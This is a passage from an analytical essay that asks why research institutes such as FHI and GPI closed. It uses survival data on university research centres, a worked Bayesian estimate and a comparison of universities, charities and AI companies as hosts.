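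GPI's record was weaker in economics. Affiliates wrote all the papers on its list from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, and an affiliate's paper adds less to the host university's standing than one by the university's own staff.

The second premise is too narrow, because universities also consider other things. In 2025 a committee at Duke University reviewed 27 research centres. Duke's *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary Research Centers Results in Sunsetting of Three Units* lists the committee's five criteria: engagement with staff and students, fit with the university's priorities, excellent research, prospects of lasting, and reasonable administrative needs. A centre could do well on four of the five even if no discipline admired its papers.

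These criteria would not have helped FHI much, since it taught no courses and needed a great deal of administration. Good papers may not be enough under them either. One of the three centres that Duke decided to close studied the demography of ageing. By the university's own account, it had produced numerous groundbreaking peer-reviewed publications and won federal grants. The official in charge said the closures would let Duke concentrate on research communities "engaging the broadest number of faculty and students".

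GPI also published well and closed, so its journal record did not guarantee its survival, whatever the reason for the closure.

### Cost, patrons and growth

One objection to the third premise is that universities are slow to close centres. In 2012 the new president of the University of Minnesota ordered a review of its centres, expecting to find some that were no longer relevant. According to the Star Tribune's *Under the lens* (2012), his staff started with a list of 265, found 16 more, and removed dozens that turned out not to be centres. Of the 241 that remained, 9 per cent had closed or were going to. A university without an accurate list of its centres is unlikely to close each one as soon as it becomes a burden.

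But a host's slowness protects an institute only if the institute can carry on when the host does nothing. FHI needed regular appointments and renewals, so a passive host would have closed it almost as surely as a hostile one. CHAI's professors at Berkeley would keep their jobs if the university did nothing. The third premise is therefore roughly right for institutes that depend on short contracts, but much weaker for those with permanent senior staff.

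When universities review their centres, the resources a centre uses can outweigh the quality of its work. Minnesota's school of public affairs moved two centres to other colleges, even though it thought their work was good, because "the opportunity costs of continued support were too high". The university's medical school deliberately ignored money when it reviewed its centres. Its senior associate dean explained that a centre that costs the school nothing still takes up people's time and attention. That argument is a good reply to the common defence that FHI covered its own costs.

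The medical school's panel also recommended closing a diabetes centre, partly because few people came to its symposium and its website was "extraordinarily meager". An out-of-date website like FHI's may harm an institute more than its researchers think.

The fourth premise leaves out the benefits a successful institute brings its host, for which a dean will accept a lot of paperwork. Minnesota's institute for disability policy received $127,000 from the university in one year and raised $25.3 million in grants, almost $200 for every dollar the university gave. Membership of a physics institute helped Minnesota keep a professor to whom Michigan State had offered a $1.5 million chair.

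FHI's grants may have brought few benefits to the faculty that hosted it. Success protects an institute only when the unit that does the work of hosting it shares in the benefits. An institute can arrange this, for example by paying for some of the host's teaching, or it can stay small, as GPI did.

So the conclusion does not follow as a general law. Without a time limit it is also nearly trivial, because almost every institute closes eventually. The more interesting claim is that universities close speculative institutes much sooner than other institutes.

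### How long research centres usually last

The best figures come from American engineering. The US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) funds new university centres for about ten years, then expects them to find other money. Its Engineering Research Centers have large grants and combine research with teaching. A second programme supports smaller groups of researchers, and companies help to fund and direct their work.

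*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) reports a survey of the directors of the larger centres. *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) describes interviews with people from the smaller ones. The table compares their results with the two university reviews.

| Source | Centres | Outcome |
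|---|---|---|
| Williams and Lewis | 33 engineering centres after NSF funding ended | 27 still running in January 2010 |
| Gray and colleagues | 70 industry–university centres after NSF funding ended | Over three-quarters running a year later, about two-thirds in 2010 |
| Star Tribune | 241 centres at Minnesota | 9 per cent closed or due to close in 2012 |
| Duke University | 27 interdisciplinary centres | Three due to close |

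The first two rows cover many years and the last two cover single reviews, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they can be consistent. If a university closed 10 per cent of its centres every five years, about 66 per cent would remain after twenty years (0.9^4).

Some of the smaller centres had survived for 20 to 25 years without NSF money. Gray and colleagues also studied four that failed, for reasons including poor planning for the end of the grant, loss of university support, and leaders who left without a suitable successor. FHI lost its host's support while it still had money. GPI's director resigned when money was harder to find, which is closer to the usual pattern.

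These rates are probably too optimistic for an institute like FHI. Engineering centres have laboratories, graduate students and companies that want their results, and most of their senior researchers are ordinary professors. NSF also selected them and told them from the start to prepare for the end of its support.

Survival also overstates how well the centres did. Williams and Lewis found that more than 80 per cent of the engineering centres had less money after NSF funding ended, and most reported doing more short-term, applied work as they came to rely on industry. The centres had used NSF's money for the work that was hardest to fund elsewhere, including basic research. The directors said that companies valued long-term research but that most would not pay for it.

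A centre can keep its name and offices while giving up the research that justified starting it. Such a change is better evidence for pessimism about whether a university can host this research than the closures are. Cambridge's CSER, which seems to be moving towards policy and present dangers, may be an example.

*Building and Sustaining Successful Complex Research, Education, and Engagement Collaborations* (2025) is still more pessimistic, claiming that few centres ever make the difference their founders intended. This claim is based on several decades of observation, not on a count. But the paper also describes two university centres that have been influential for more than thirty years, so the difficulty can be overcome.

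### How much two closures can show

Suppose a third of all research centres close within twenty years. The chance that two particular centres both close is one in nine if the closures are independent, and one in three if whatever closes one also closes the other. Two closures would therefore not be very surprising even if universities treated speculative research like any other research.

FHI and GPI were far from independent cases. They shared a university, faculty and main funder, belonged to the same movement, and closed within sixteen months of each other. A short calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this matters.

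The first hypothesis, "unsuitable", is that universities are bad hosts and an institute of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of closing within twenty years. The second, "ordinary", is that the chance is 30 per cent, about the same as for other centres. Someone who starts out undecided gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent, then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second.

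One closure gives a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and two independent closures give the square of that, about 7.1. But if the same cause closed both institutes, the ratio stays at about 2.7.

CSER and CHAI, which have both been open for at least ten years, are also evidence. Suppose an institute has a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long if universities are unsuitable, and an 80 per cent chance if the risk of closure is ordinary. Each survivor then multiplies the odds that universities are unsuitable by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and the two together multiply them by about 0.39.

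| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Probability that universities are unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent closures | 7.1 | 88 per cent |
| Two closures with one cause | 2.7 | 73 per cent |
| Two independent closures and two survivors | 2.8 | 74 per cent |
| Two closures with one cause and two survivors | 1.04 | 51 per cent |

In the last row the evidence cancels out almost exactly, so the person remains undecided. The results depend on the numbers chosen, but the gap between the first and last rows comes entirely from how one counts the same four institutes.

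The truth about the closures probably lies between the two extremes. A single cause is unlikely, because FHI closed with money it couldn't spend, while GPI may have run short. CSER and CHAI, which survived, are not fully independent either, because they have also had money from Open Philanthropy. The choice of cases is also biased, because people ask whether a university can host such research in response to the closures of FHI and GPI. They need to look just as hard for institutes that quietly stayed open.

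### What a university offers in return

The pessimistic argument covers only the drawbacks of being at a university. FHI's staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because Oxford's name gave them standing. Sandberg names eight FHI members whom the British Parliament invited to speak, and the same researchers at an unknown charity might have waited longer for those invitations. However, an organization can keep its standing after it leaves a university, as GovAI's popularity with applicants shows.

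Students are harder to replace, since an independent institute normally can't award degrees. From 2018 FHI funded doctoral students at Oxford in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The students gave the institute expertise that its philosophers lacked, and the faculty did not have to create posts for them.

A university also has libraries and many experts within walking distance. Libraries matter less than they used to because so many papers are free online. The experts still matter for work that crosses disciplines, though Oxford's structure could make them hard to hire.

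Another advantage of a university is its independence from the companies whose products its researchers study. A university may accept money from business, but it doesn't normally lose revenue if one of its philosophers concludes that a company should stop building a product. This independence is limited when an institute relies on one foundation, as FHI did in its last years.

Bostrom saw an advantage in Oxford's slowness. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, he complained of a thousand meetings and emails but also found "spaces and hiding places" where odd ideas could grow. Administrators at a more efficient university might have intervened in FHI sooner.

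### Charities and AI companies as hosts

An independent charity can hire whom it likes, so the second and fourth premises hardly apply to it. The Edison Welding Institute began as a research centre at Ohio State University and became a separate non-profit that does about $25 million of research a year, according to Gray and colleagues. It later paid to join three of Ohio State's centres, so leaving a university need not end cooperation with it. But few companies have an immediate use for population ethics, as they do for better welding.

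Independence also makes an institute more vulnerable to funding cuts. Cossins reported in *Private Labs Are Suffering* that the Boston Biomedical Research Institute closed after 44 years because it relied too heavily on shrinking federal grants. A university still pays a professor whose grant ends, but a charity without grants has to dismiss people.

An AI company can also pay well and appoint people quickly, and its researchers can test ideas on the most advanced models. For example, the obvious next step for Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown, after the grid experiments, is to try it on systems that people use. Some conceptual work would therefore probably go faster inside a company than at GPI.

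But a version of the second premise also applies to a company, because it will tend to favour research that helps its products or reputation. FHI's papers on alien civilisations would have been as hard to justify there as in a philosophy faculty. The engineering centres found that firms seldom pay for long-term research, but this is only indirect evidence about AI companies, since those firms were paying for work at a university and an AI company would employ the researchers itself.

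The greater difficulty is conflict of interest. Suppose a philosopher employed by an AI company concludes that its models can probably suffer, or that nobody should build the next one. If the company took that conclusion seriously, it would have to spend a lot of money or give up a product. It might still publish the work, but outsiders could reasonably wonder which other conclusions it had not published. Companies are therefore better hosts for research on how to make a system safe than on whether anyone should build it.

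### Arrangements that might help

Several proposals would keep such institutes in universities while reducing the risk of closure. The effects in the table are estimates, because the reasons for both closures remain uncertain.

| Arrangement | Premise it answers | Likely effect at FHI | Likely effect at GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who get on well with the host | 3 and 4 | Fewer quarrels and easier appointments | Little |
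| A host above faculty level | 2 | Easier senior appointments outside philosophy | Little, unless the faculty wanted it closed |
| More administrators | 4 | A smaller burden on the faculty | Little, as it had grants for operations |
| An outside charity | 4 | Faster purchases and outside contracts | Little, as a charity already held some of its money |
| Some permanent posts | 3 | A small group that outlasted the freeze | More continuity after the director resigned |
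| A planned end date | None, but it makes closure less harmful | An orderly departure | Earlier warning for staff and funders |

In the section of his report headed "So, you want to start another FHI?", Sandberg tells founders to put ideas and talented people first, tolerate eccentrics, use short contracts and hold few planning meetings. Most of this advice is about doing original research and does little to keep a host happy, and short contracts make the third premise more dangerous. Sandberg does warn founders not to ignore institutional politics, and elsewhere he recommends finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders". Ó hÉigeartaigh did this well at FHI for a time, so the advice is realistic, but the arrangement is fragile if it depends on one administrator who may leave.

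Sandberg quotes a colleague's warning that a manager who copied only FHI's structure would leave out whatever made the institute work.

In his personal essay after the closure, Sandberg wrote that FHI may have developed a shared picture of the future that needed more challenge. He hoped for several separate institutes that would criticise each other and not all fail together. If three institutes each had an independent one in three chance of closing, the chance of losing all three would be about 4 per cent. That chance would be much higher if they shared a funder.

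One proposal is to place such an institute above the faculty, in a division or an interdisciplinary school, which can judge a biologist without requiring her to be a good philosopher. Of all the proposals, this one most directly addresses the mismatch between FHI's standards and those of its faculty, and the Uehiro institute's move shows that Oxford can arrange it. But a higher host can still close a centre. The 27 centres that Duke reviewed already belonged to university-wide institutes and initiatives.

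The most useful administrators to fund would have been in the faculty's office, because FHI's own administrators could not do the steps reserved for the faculty. If each administrator cost £50,000 a year, employing four for five years would have cost £1 million, less than 8 per cent of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. If the faculty had accepted this help but kept the freeze, that would have shown that a lack of capacity was not its main reason for the freeze.

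The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an outside charity that helps CHAI, offers free services to university groups. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and by July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) gives examples of these services, including hiring a software engineer, paying contractors abroad, and finding a research assistant for a month at two days' notice.

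People who use BERI's service value it. BERI surveyed 58 people at 14 university groups and received 28 replies in January 2022. Respondents reported that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that 54 per cent would have been slower or taken more of their own time. The replies were anonymous, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the help.

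Kulveit's epidemic forecasts seem an ideal project for a charity like BERI, which could have hired the outside software engineers without going through the faculty. FHI was one of BERI's partners, but it is unclear whether anyone asked BERI to take on the work.

Funders can also divide a grant from the start. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $380,800 to the University of Chicago and BERI for one student research programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. This works well for a summer programme. At a larger institute, the host university might object to keeping the legal responsibilities if much of the money went elsewhere.

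In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, Richard Chappell objected that short contracts discourage good researchers in mid-career. A professor with children is unlikely to give up a permanent job for a two-year post, however much she loves the subject. Another participant thought the insecurity probably harmed people's mental health. These serious problems count against Sandberg's claim that short contracts filter out careerists.

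But permanent posts are expensive. At £75,000 a year each, the £13.3 million grant could have paid for 40 people for nearly four and a half years. Invested in a fund that pays out 4 per cent a year, it could have paid for about seven people permanently. Seven people could not have done everything that 40 did, and the terms of the grant may not have allowed an endowment. The faculty would also have had to approve the appointments, so candidates would have needed the conventional record that the second premise describes. The best compromise is probably a few permanent researchers who are strong by ordinary standards, with a larger group on contracts long enough for risky work.

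The ERC Association, which publishes guidance for NSF's engineering centres, advises them to seek permanent support in years four to six, while the university and its partners are still enthusiastic. FHI's best opportunity to ask came later, between the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the freeze in 2020.

A friend of Sandberg's suggested that every organisation should close after twenty years and restart if it is still useful. This accepts the pessimists' conclusion and tries to make closure harmless. If FHI had known it would close in 2025, it could have begun moving its teams out around 2020, when it still had most of its staff. But a good researcher has little reason to join in year eighteen, and a host that knows the end is coming has less reason to fix problems. The host would therefore have to promise in writing to keep approving appointments until the closing date.
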